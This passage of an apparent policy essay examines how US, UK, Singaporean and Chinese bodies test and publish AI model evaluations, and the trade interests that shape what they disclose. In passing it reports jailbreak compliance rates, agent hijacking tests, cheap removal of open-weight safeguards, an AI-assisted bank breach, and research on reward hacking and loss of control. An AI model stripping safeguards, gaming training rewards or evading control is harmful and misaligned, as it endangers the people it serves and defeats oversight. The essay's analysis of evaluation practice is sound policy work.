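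### Two letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and build up the field of evaluation. That argument applies equally to tests of American and Chinese models. He also praised CAISI for publicly showing the "relative capability of leading Chinese AI models compared to U.S. offerings" and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

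"Offerings" is a sales term, and both CAISI publications that Budd cited are about DeepSeek. In his second argument, publication is useful because it steers customers towards American products, so a report on an American model's faults would defeat the purpose. Budd didn't ask CAISI to withhold such reports, and his first argument covers them, but he gave no example of one. He also didn't mention that the V4 Pro report he cited found the Chinese model cheaper than its closest American rival on most tests.

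Khanna's letter to Lutnick of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) covered much more than Kimi K3. He asked for answers to four questions by 1 September. In the first, he asked why the White House had removed CAISI's leaders, why CAISI had taken down the documents about the testing agreements, and why officials had blocked its reports. The other three were about Chinese models. His main complaint about publication was the missing findings on propaganda, which the AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish "as appropriate".

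Khanna treats publication mainly as a warning about a foreign adversary. His question about the blocked reports could cover American models, but he didn't ask what the government had found in them. The two letters come from different parties and criticize different decisions, but neither mentions a hospital or ministry that might want to know an American model's weaknesses before buying it.

No public reply to either letter had come to light by early December. CAISI resumed publication three weeks after Budd's letter, though there is no evidence that the letter was the cause. Its next report after Khanna's letter came out on 17 September and covered cyber capabilities, so it did not resolve his complaint about propaganda.

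The Just Security essay makes a better case for concentrating on Chinese models than either letter does. The author argues that American developers test their models rigorously and publish a lot about them, while Chinese developers do neither. UK AISI had published only on American systems until 2026. On this view, CAISI corrects an imbalance by testing Chinese models. The author adds that published evidence would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions on Chinese models as protectionism. That argument would be more convincing if CAISI also published what it found wrong with American models. The author does want the eventual safety standards to apply to both.

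### Selection by result and selection by nationality

Suppose that an American and a Chinese model are equally good, and that an evaluator measures the difference between them with a standard error of 5 points. About half the comparisons will by chance favour the American model and half the Chinese one. If the evaluator publishes all of them, the average difference is close to zero. If it publishes only the American wins, the average published lead is

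5 × √(2/π) ≈ 4 points

Every published score is reported honestly, but the lead comes entirely from choosing which scores to publish. More testing doesn't help, because the average lead across a hundred such reports is still about 4 points. Committing to a set of benchmarks in advance, as CAISI says it did for V4 Pro, doesn't help either if the evaluator can see the results before deciding whether to publish.

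An error of 5 points is realistic, since CAISI's standard errors for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on PortBench, its private software test, imply an error of about 5.2 points in the difference between the two models' scores. How much harm the selection does depends on the true gap.

| True American lead | Share of comparisons published | Average published lead |
|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 16% | 2.6 points |
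| 0 | 50% | 4.0 points |
| 5 points | 84% | 6.4 points |
| 20 points | Almost 100% | 20.0 points |

In the first row, the American model is worse, but a reader of the published reports would think it was better. In the last row, selective publication makes no difference because the American model practically always wins. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 36 points on PortBench, about seven standard errors, so selective publication could not have produced that gap. Selective publication could more easily distort close results, such as those in mathematics or general knowledge.

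CAISI doesn't seem to choose which evaluations to publish by their results, since it published findings that favoured V4 Pro on cost and GLM-5.2 on capability. But nobody outside the government knows how many of the unpublished evaluations were of Chinese models, or how those models did. CAISI could settle the question by publishing a dated list of the models it has tested, without scores, and leaving unreleased models off until they launch.

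Selection by nationality is plainly visible in the publication record, and it does a different kind of harm. An evaluator might test one Chinese and one American model for the same ten faults and find four in the Chinese model and three in the American one. If it publishes a report on the Chinese model only, everything in the report can be true, but a buyer who reads it will probably think the American model has none of those faults.

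Comparisons that include American reference models only partly solve the problem, because a buyer also needs to know whether the better product is good enough. In the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, the American reference models did far better than DeepSeek's but still complied with 8% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. Anyone running a service on those models would want to know which requests they complied with. CAISI may have investigated this, but its published reports are about the flaws in competitors' models.

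The most important gaps in the published results are probably in biology and chemistry. CAISI's public reports measure dangerous capability mainly in cyber, and its biology test of GLM-5.2 didn't check whether the answers were right. There are good security reasons to be careful about publishing such results, whichever country a model comes from. But the country that exports the most capable models has the most to gain in trade from silence about what those models can do.

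### What developers disclose

Developers publish some government findings in the system cards, also called model cards, that they usually release with a new model. These cards describe the model's abilities, safeguards and test results. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI.

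Including the British entries counts in the companies' favour, since a seller has an obvious reason to leave out a government's list of its product's faults. The absence of American entries is hard to interpret. CAISI may have found nothing that the British hadn't, its findings may be classified, or the companies may have left them out. A lack of resources may also explain it. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and says UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

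A system card is also a poor substitute for a government report, because the company selling the model writes it. The company decides how much of a finding to include and whether to call a problem fixed, and readers can't compare its account with CAISI's.

In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, though its work apparently had little influence on the decision to impose controls. CAISI published no report on the model then or after the government lifted the controls. Foreign customers had seen the US government treat an American product as too dangerous to export and then allow it again, but they had only Anthropic's account of what had changed in it.

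US government buyers are better placed than foreign ones to evaluate the models they buy. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, CAISI will support evaluations when agencies buy AI through a shared platform called USAi. A foreign ministry considering the same models has to rely on the developers' system cards and whatever other governments publish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one example, the cyber results for GPT-5.5 that UK AISI released under its own name.

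## Britain and Singapore: selling the testing rather than the model

UK AISI could publish GPT-5.5's cyber results without hurting a British exporter, because OpenAI is American. London-based Google DeepMind also belongs to an American company. Britain and Singapore have few frontier models to sell, so both governments are trying to build an industry in AI assurance, meaning the testing, auditing and certification of AI systems for their developers and buyers. A country that exports assurance sells judgements on other people's products, which gives it less reason to overrate a domestic model. But both governments also want companies to adopt AI quickly, and Britain has signed commercial agreements with the companies whose models it tests.

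### UK AISI's place in government

Until July 2026, UK AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also promoted AI as a source of economic growth. The institute and the department's growth agenda sometimes made news together. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported both that the institute was replacing "Safety" in its name with "Security" and that Anthropic would help to modernise public services.

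Andy Burnham abolished DSIT when he became prime minister in July 2026, but he kept testing and promotion together. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to pursue AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation".

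Trade promotion belongs to a different department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That department also took on AI adoption in the wider economy (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Britain therefore keeps its testers further from its trade officials than the United States does, where both answer to the Secretary of Commerce. The separation is incomplete because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds posts in both departments, though Ball doubts that he will oversee much of this work day to day.

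Some people have done both jobs too. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she stepped back, Narayan thanked her for building the institute and for "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK", the areas where the government wants companies to put data centres (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). An adviser trying to attract data centres has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that would use them, though nothing suggests that her two roles affected a test result.

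Members of Parliament have objected more strongly to another overlap. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, stayed on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder, after taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA doesn't test models, but it funds AI research.

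### Agreements with the companies under test

DSIT signed three agreements with leading AI developers in 2025: the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December. Each covers business and safety research in the same few pages.

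| Company | Business and public services | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI tools for government websites and services; support for start-ups; the supply chain for advanced AI | Continued research with UK AISI on capabilities and risks |
| OpenAI | AI in government and business; possible part in AI Growth Zones | Possible new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI |
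| Google DeepMind | Possible "Gemini for Government"; a Gemini for England's school curriculum; automated laboratories | Priority access to frontier models for UK AISI; joint research |

None of the agreements is legally binding or promises a specific amount of investment. DSIT and Google DeepMind went furthest in addressing conflicts of interest. They stated that the agreement would neither help nor hurt Google in future tenders, and that they did not intend to do anything that would create an organisational conflict of interest in procurement. That clause protects Google's competitors, but it doesn't cover what happens if UK AISI finds a serious flaw in Gemini while officials are considering it for schools.

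UK AISI also has its own research agreement with Google DeepMind. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced shared data, joint publications and joint work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Researchers who work alongside a developer can learn things that outsiders with only model access can't, but they also become co-authors with people whose products their colleagues have to evaluate.

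The agreements haven't stopped UK AISI from reporting unwelcome findings, as its report on cheating and its entries in the companies' system cards show. Its most unwelcome statement came in a letter it wrote to Prime Minister Burnham on 29 November 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that UK AISI described current safety methods as having "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. The prime minister's office published the letter a day later, which a government that cared only about attracting AI companies would not have done.

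But a warning about the whole industry does not cause any one company to lose sales. Findings that could, such as flaws in a particular model, reach the public mostly through those system cards.

UK AISI's more serious weakness is that it has no legal power to demand a model. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. UK AISI regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). When the government confirmed on 12 October that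 testing was under way, the models had been on sale for almost three weeks, so UK AISI could no longer influence whether or how the companies released them.

UK AISI can't test new American models before release without the goodwill of American companies and, apparently, of the American government. British participation in joint tests like the one of Kimi K3 is therefore a slightly weaker guarantee than it seemed.

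### An industry worth £1 billion, or perhaps £18.8 billion

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out the plan for selling assurance. By the government's estimate, the industry had over 524 companies in 2024, employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. It could add more than £18.8 billion by 2035 (Cavanaugh and Camilleri give the date as 2030). That would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. The count of firms is uncertain, since the roadmap's introduction estimates that there are 161 UK-based assurance firms and doesn't explain the difference.

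The £18.8 billion forecast holds only "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". Assurance firms will have more to check if more organisations use AI. This gives the government a reason to want tests that reassure people, although false reassurance would eventually put them off using AI.

UK AISI has had a part in these plans from early on. In its 2024 study of the market, DSIT promised to "drive demand" for assurance with an online platform, and to increase supply partly by working with industry and the institute. In the roadmap, however, the government described UK AISI's remit as narrower than assurance. The institute studies security risks from advanced AI, while an assurance firm might check whether a recruitment tool discriminates.

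The government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certifying the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms. It chose to start with people because it judged the market too immature for the other two. A consortium was to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an assessor needs, and an £11 million fund would pay for new testing methods. The government put the certification of AI products outside the roadmap's scope, so a foreign buyer might eventually learn that a British assessor was well qualified but would get no official British verdict on the model.

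The later steps have been slow and mostly organisational. techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, announced in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that it would lead the consortium's industry advisory group. BCS, the professional body for computing, is in charge of professional standards, while UK AISI and the National Physical Laboratory work on measurement. UKAS, which accredits British certifiers, is developing accreditation for those that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Like the NIST documents in the American export programme, that standard covers an organisation's procedures rather than what its models can do. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government added AI verification to the fields in which it thinks Britain can lead. Verification means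 checking claims about how developers built and tested their systems. The government promised to give details of its support later.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri go further and propose that UK AISI anchor the industry. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running tests. If Inspect became the standard, they argue, British firms would have "a distinct advantage", because they could hire people trained on it and work with the team that maintains it. UK AISI could also help set the requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and UKAS could certify the firms that met them.

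This is a sensible industrial policy, but UK AISI would be promoting British testing firms while helping to decide which of them were good enough, a dual mandate it has so far mostly avoided. If a rival institute in Japan or Canada wrote better software than Inspect, UK AISI would have a commercial reason not to switch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that their plan would take the institute beyond its remit and need a deliberate political decision.

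### Singapore tests the application

Singapore started earlier and has been more open about the commercial purpose. In 2022 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and develops the country's digital industries, launched AI Verify, a voluntary framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their AI systems against eleven governance principles. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that IMDA has mapped the principles to NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, among others. A company in Singapore can therefore present its results in terms that an American or European customer may already use.

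IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how they paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The 17 organisations and 16 testing firms came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries.

The testers examined the finished application, not the model inside it. The AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons. First, how much error is tolerable depends on the use, and a clinic can accept less than a customer service desk. Second, connecting a model to an organisation's data and systems adds new places for things to go wrong. For example, a hospital's assistant might summarise records perfectly but fetch the wrong patient's file, a dangerous error that testing the model alone would not catch.

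After the pilot, IMDA drafted a Starter Kit of voluntary testing guidelines. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit covered four risks at first: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. These risks matter to a bank or an airline, but none is a dangerous capability of the kind CAISI and UK AISI test for.

The successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025 and continues to match companies with testers. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists its aims as lowering barriers to adoption, informing standards and supporting a viable market for assurance. In *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, the digital ministry (MDDI) similarly presented the original pilot as a way to shape future standards and "grow the local and international third-party AI assurance markets".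 The pilot was open to foreign testing firms, so the benefit to Singapore can't be limited to its own firms' fees. The government seems to hope Singapore will become the place where companies go to have AI tested, much as they already do for arbitration or ship finance.

Singapore also has its own models. The national programme AI Singapore develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. The pilot was not designed to test SEA-LION itself. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* says testing focused on the application, "not the underlying foundation model". A company could have entered a chatbot built on SEA-LION, but the result would have described the chatbot. No published result from the scheme compares SEA-LION with a foreign rival, so Singapore has avoided the problem that CAISI created when it ranked American models against Chinese ones. But the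 scheme has not shown whether Singapore would publish a bad result for a national model. Singapore does test language models elsewhere. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit* describes a separate red-teaming exercise on how models handle the languages and cultures of the Asia-Pacific.

### Trust pays, and so do customers who pass

An exporter of models gains when its own models do well, while an exporter of assurance needs buyers to trust its certificates, and they have little reason to trust certificates that everyone gets. But most testing firms are paid by the companies they test, and those companies want to pass, so the firms also have a reason to be lenient.

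Suppose a testing firm could earn an extra £1 million a year by relaxing its standards for clients who would otherwise go elsewhere. If it has a 10% chance each year of being exposed and losing £8 million in business, its expected annual loss is £800,000, so relaxing its standards is profitable. At a 15% chance, the expected loss rises to £1.2 million, which is more than the extra income.

Suppose that a scandal would also cost other British testing firms a total of £20 million, because foreign buyers would trust all British certificates less. The lenient firm has no reason to count that loss. For the country, the 10% chance of a scandal now has an expected cost of £2.8 million, against a gain of £1 million. A government that wants to export assurance should therefore be stricter than its own firms would choose to be. This is the best reason to expect assurance exporters to measure more honestly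 than model exporters do, although it assumes that buyers find out about bad tests.

The British government's behaviour partly fits. In a document meant to promote the industry, it wrote that the quality of the industry's goods and services is "currently unclear" and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues the existing certifications in AI assurance. It also cited an estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Singapore has also been candid. IMDA and the foundation concluded from the pilot that human experts are essential at every stage of testing. Singapore's Economic Development Board, whose job is to attract foreign investment, carried an article in which Shameek Kundu, the foundation's head, warned that the technology "is not good enough for us to blindly trust" (EDB).

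The opposing evidence is mostly about who has influence over audits. Companies can withhold information their auditors need, and British assurance firms told the government that this happens often. For now, the British government's remedy is to map what information auditors need and write guidelines later. Both governments also judge their programmes by adoption and market size, which go up when clients pass. The most useful figure would be the share of clients that fail, but the British government didn't ask firms to report it, and Singapore designed its pilot to produce lessons about testing rather than a list of passes and failures. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether an assurance industry is strict or lenient until something goes wrong.

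### When several countries run the same test

A buyer who distrusts one country's testers might trust a result that several countries reached, which is part of the appeal of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Government institutes founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the new name to December 2025, when Britain also became the coordinator. The members described the change as a "re-focus" on testing methods.

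They also began to talk more about business. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's reasons for seeking a shared understanding of AI systems include building trust and supporting "confident adoption". Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* adds innovation, jobs and business opportunities. Agreed methods would make it easier for a British or Singaporean firm to sell its tests abroad, so the coordinator has a commercial interest in the outcome, though a fairly harmless one if the methods are good.

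In the first joint exercise, members tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for academic knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. They used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (no relation to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI), so the two countries that most want to export assurance supplied the testing software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes says that members debugged the code together and compared how differences in method affected the results. The exercise led to the warning that small changes in method can have a large effect. Members focused more on lessons about procedure than on the scores, so the exercise is better evidence that results differ than of how much they differ.

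For the second, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards varied in strength between languages and types of harm, and AI judges varied in how reliably they could replace human reviewers. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a good safety score in English to a ministry in Nairobi whose staff would use the model in Kiswahili, where its safeguards might be weaker.

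The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents. One part dealt with leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the other with cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. Again the participants were mainly interested in method. The network has since used the experience to agree on a list of good practices for automated tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the list, along with the questions that remain open.

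These exercises can't yet do much to expose a biased evaluator, because honest evaluators also get different results. Suppose two countries each put their own sample of 200 harmful prompts to a model that refuses 80% of such requests. By chance alone, their results could easily differ by up to 8 percentage points. Differences in translation, settings and grading would add to that. If one country reported a refusal rate 10 points higher than the other, it might be protecting an exporter, or it might have a lenient AI judge. A gap between countries will be good evidence of bias only once the members have standardised their methods.

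It would also help if the United States, the largest exporter, took part. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants in the language exercise, including every member of the network except the United States.

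## China: domestic approval, voluntary testing and the export of open-weight models

China doesn't belong to the network, although Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. In China, companies must pass safety tests before they offer a chatbot to the public, and they can also volunteer for tests by research institutes. The compulsory tests are mostly about what a model may say. The voluntary ones come closer to measuring dangerous capabilities, but the testers often don't reveal which model got which result. There is little evidence that either kind of test helps sell Chinese models abroad.

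### Registering a chatbot

The compulsory tests began with the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued in 2023. Providers must "adhere to core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion or damages the national image, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Anyone offering a chatbot or image generator to the public has to register it. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes several rounds of direct model testing by the authorities. The CAC then publishes the registered services in batches, such as the one listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2025).

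Developers also have to test their own models. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out the method. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, which have to test their own models, helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Each developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks.

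| Category | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of them in the first two rows. The first row includes terrorism, violence and pornography as well as separatism and subversion, so not all of it is political in the narrow sense.

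The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. Two smaller banks test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model can't pass by refusing every political question.

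Some risks barely affect the result. If 20 of the 2,000 questions were about privacy, a model that failed all 20 would lose about one percentage point and could still pass. Politics matters more in the filters. Developers must keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, which needs to cover only the first two risk categories, with twice as many words per risk in the first.

*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft, reports that developers could hire an outside tester but almost none did. Inflated self-test results are not enough, because developers must also pass the government's own tests. Provincial CAC offices often demand more than the minimum. NetEase, which sells compliance services, recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%.

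### What a foreign buyer learns from approval

The 31 risks include no dangerous capabilities. An earlier technical document had told developers to watch for models that could write malware, replicate themselves or help make biological or chemical weapons. The 2024 draft dropped that passage, Bit Wise notes, and the final list of risks doesn't restore it. A recipe for nerve gas would presumably count as endangering national security, but nobody is required to test whether the model's recipe would work. The draft's tests also used only plain questions and answers, with no jailbreak attempts.

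The tests in the Chinese standard leave out harms that have already happened. In September and October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, writes that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. None of the tests checks whether a model could help with such an attack.

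The standard goes further than CAISI's published duties in one respect, by requiring Chinese developers to inspect their own models regularly for backdoors. But a developer's own inspection would not reassure a foreign buyer worried about a deliberate backdoor.

Passing the political tests may even count against a model abroad. Developers have to run the 90% test on the model's unfiltered output, which gives them a reason to train the political limits into the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights then gets those limits too. The China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, a study of Qwen, Kimi K2 and the chatbot NurAI, treats this as the export of information control. An answer on Taiwan that satisfies the CAC could count against the model in CAISI's test for Communist Party narratives. For most foreign buyers, Chinese approval is therefore weak evidence of safety and some evidence of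 political bias.

### Voluntary tests with anonymous results

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has run voluntary tests since April 2024 with an industry alliance that brings in the companies. The ministry also promotes the industry, so CAICT has a conflict of interest a little like CAISI's.

CAICT's results so far don't read like advertising. In July 2025 it published safety ratings for 15 models that write code, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as high for two models, medium for nine, low for three and "controllable" for one. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at three times the earlier rate when testers tried to provoke it. These figures come from ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which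 notes that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous.

Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, and it lets CAICT be frank about the industry. But a buyer who knows only that two of 15 models are high-risk can't tell which to avoid. CAICT planned to test models in June and July 2026, issue certificates and publicise the results. A certificate is easier to use in a sales pitch than an anonymous rating, and companies that do badly have little reason to show theirs.

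Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, study dangerous capabilities more directly. Their joint framework covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. Each area has a yellow line, as an early warning, and a red line. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should stop developing it, deploying it or both. No model crossed a red line in the laboratory's first round of tests, in 2025.

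Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that gives models a risk index in four areas. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that in one year the highest index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

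The platform's comparison by nationality is useful evidence about bias, because a Chinese organisation trying to help Chinese exporters would hardly have published results that favoured American models. In the earlier results, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas, while risk spiked early for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models before some of their scores came down. The American models were among the most capable at the time, so their low scores presumably reflect good safeguards.

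### Models, training and standards for developing countries

China presents its AI to other governments mainly at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned of an AI "monopoly". Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* lists training, research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models among the organization's planned benefits. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, issued at the same conference, covers both open-source cooperation and safety.

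The organisation launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. It is independent of the United Nations, and Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes it as reflecting an ambition to lead global standards and infrastructure. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says its purpose is to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". China also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

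The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* argues that open-weight models help bring Chinese technical standards to poorer countries. This could help sales. If engineers in an Ethiopian ministry learn their trade on Qwen, and the ministry then writes its tenders around Chinese standards, Chinese suppliers will have an advantage in bidding. But that advantage would come from free models and familiarity. No link to safety testing can be shown, and no foreign government is known to have chosen a Chinese model because of a CAICT rating or CAC approval.

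The work of the China AI Safety and Development Association comes closest to linking safety testing with exports. The association is a network of universities and research bodies, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, that represents China in talks with foreign institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats it as China's counterpart to the government institutes elsewhere. During the 2026 conference, the association held a closed workshop on testing advanced models. About 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and conference delegates from Britain, the United States and Singapore.

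*Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports a discussion of mutual recognition of standards but no agreement. If other countries accepted Chinese tests, Chinese exporters could avoid repeating them abroad. In his opening remarks, the computer scientist Andrew Yao called for open methods and reproducible evaluations. Those would help foreign buyers as much as Chinese sellers, though the anonymous CAICT ratings don't meet that description.

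### What the developers disclose

The results Z.ai published for GLM-5.2 gave foreign buyers strong coding scores but no information on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. CAISI presented those results alongside its own findings when it assessed the model.

GLM-5.2 resisted CAISI's publicly known hijacking attacks well enough that any company selling AI agents would be glad to advertise it, so Z.ai's silence is not good evidence that it was hiding bad results. Z.ai may not have run such tests, or may have thought that its customers cared more about coding. It has been more open at other times. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risk, but warned that companies' disclosures still generally fell short.

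DeepSeek has a worse reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI in the United States and Mistral in France, which came last, so poor safety practice isn't limited to China. DeepSeek reports benchmarks of its own choosing. It has also discussed how it stops agents from earning rewards in training without doing the task, a subject Concordia AI covered in October 2026. This is real safety work, but a bank can't learn from it what an attacker could do with the model.

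Moonshot took a different approach that month with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the model that UK AISI and CAISI had tested. The company announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills, thus advertising that its product was worse at cyber tasks. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026).

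Moonshot's precaution is more sensible for an open-weight model than trained refusals. The House committees' report of November 2026 estimated that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model cost about $4,400. Stripping them cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If a model has never learned to build exploits, removing its refusals helps an attacker much less. But hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skills, so a model that codes very well may still hack fairly well. An attacker could also train it further on the missing material. Only a capability test can show how much the precaution achieved, and CAISI had published none for K3.1 Pro by early December.

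### A strategy of dependence, or cheap and useful models

Two Republican-chaired committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on 20 November 2026, after spending seven months studying Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China announced the report in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) and, in the heading, accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

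The committees argue that Beijing is using open-weight models to make other countries dependent, much as Huawei's cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks before Congress paid to remove it. As evidence of intent, they cite a call by the State Council, China's cabinet, for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and a proposal by researchers at a state academy to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The House Homeland Security Committee also describes developers that run heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. It adds that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, which the committees take as a sign that China has begun to make money from the strategy.

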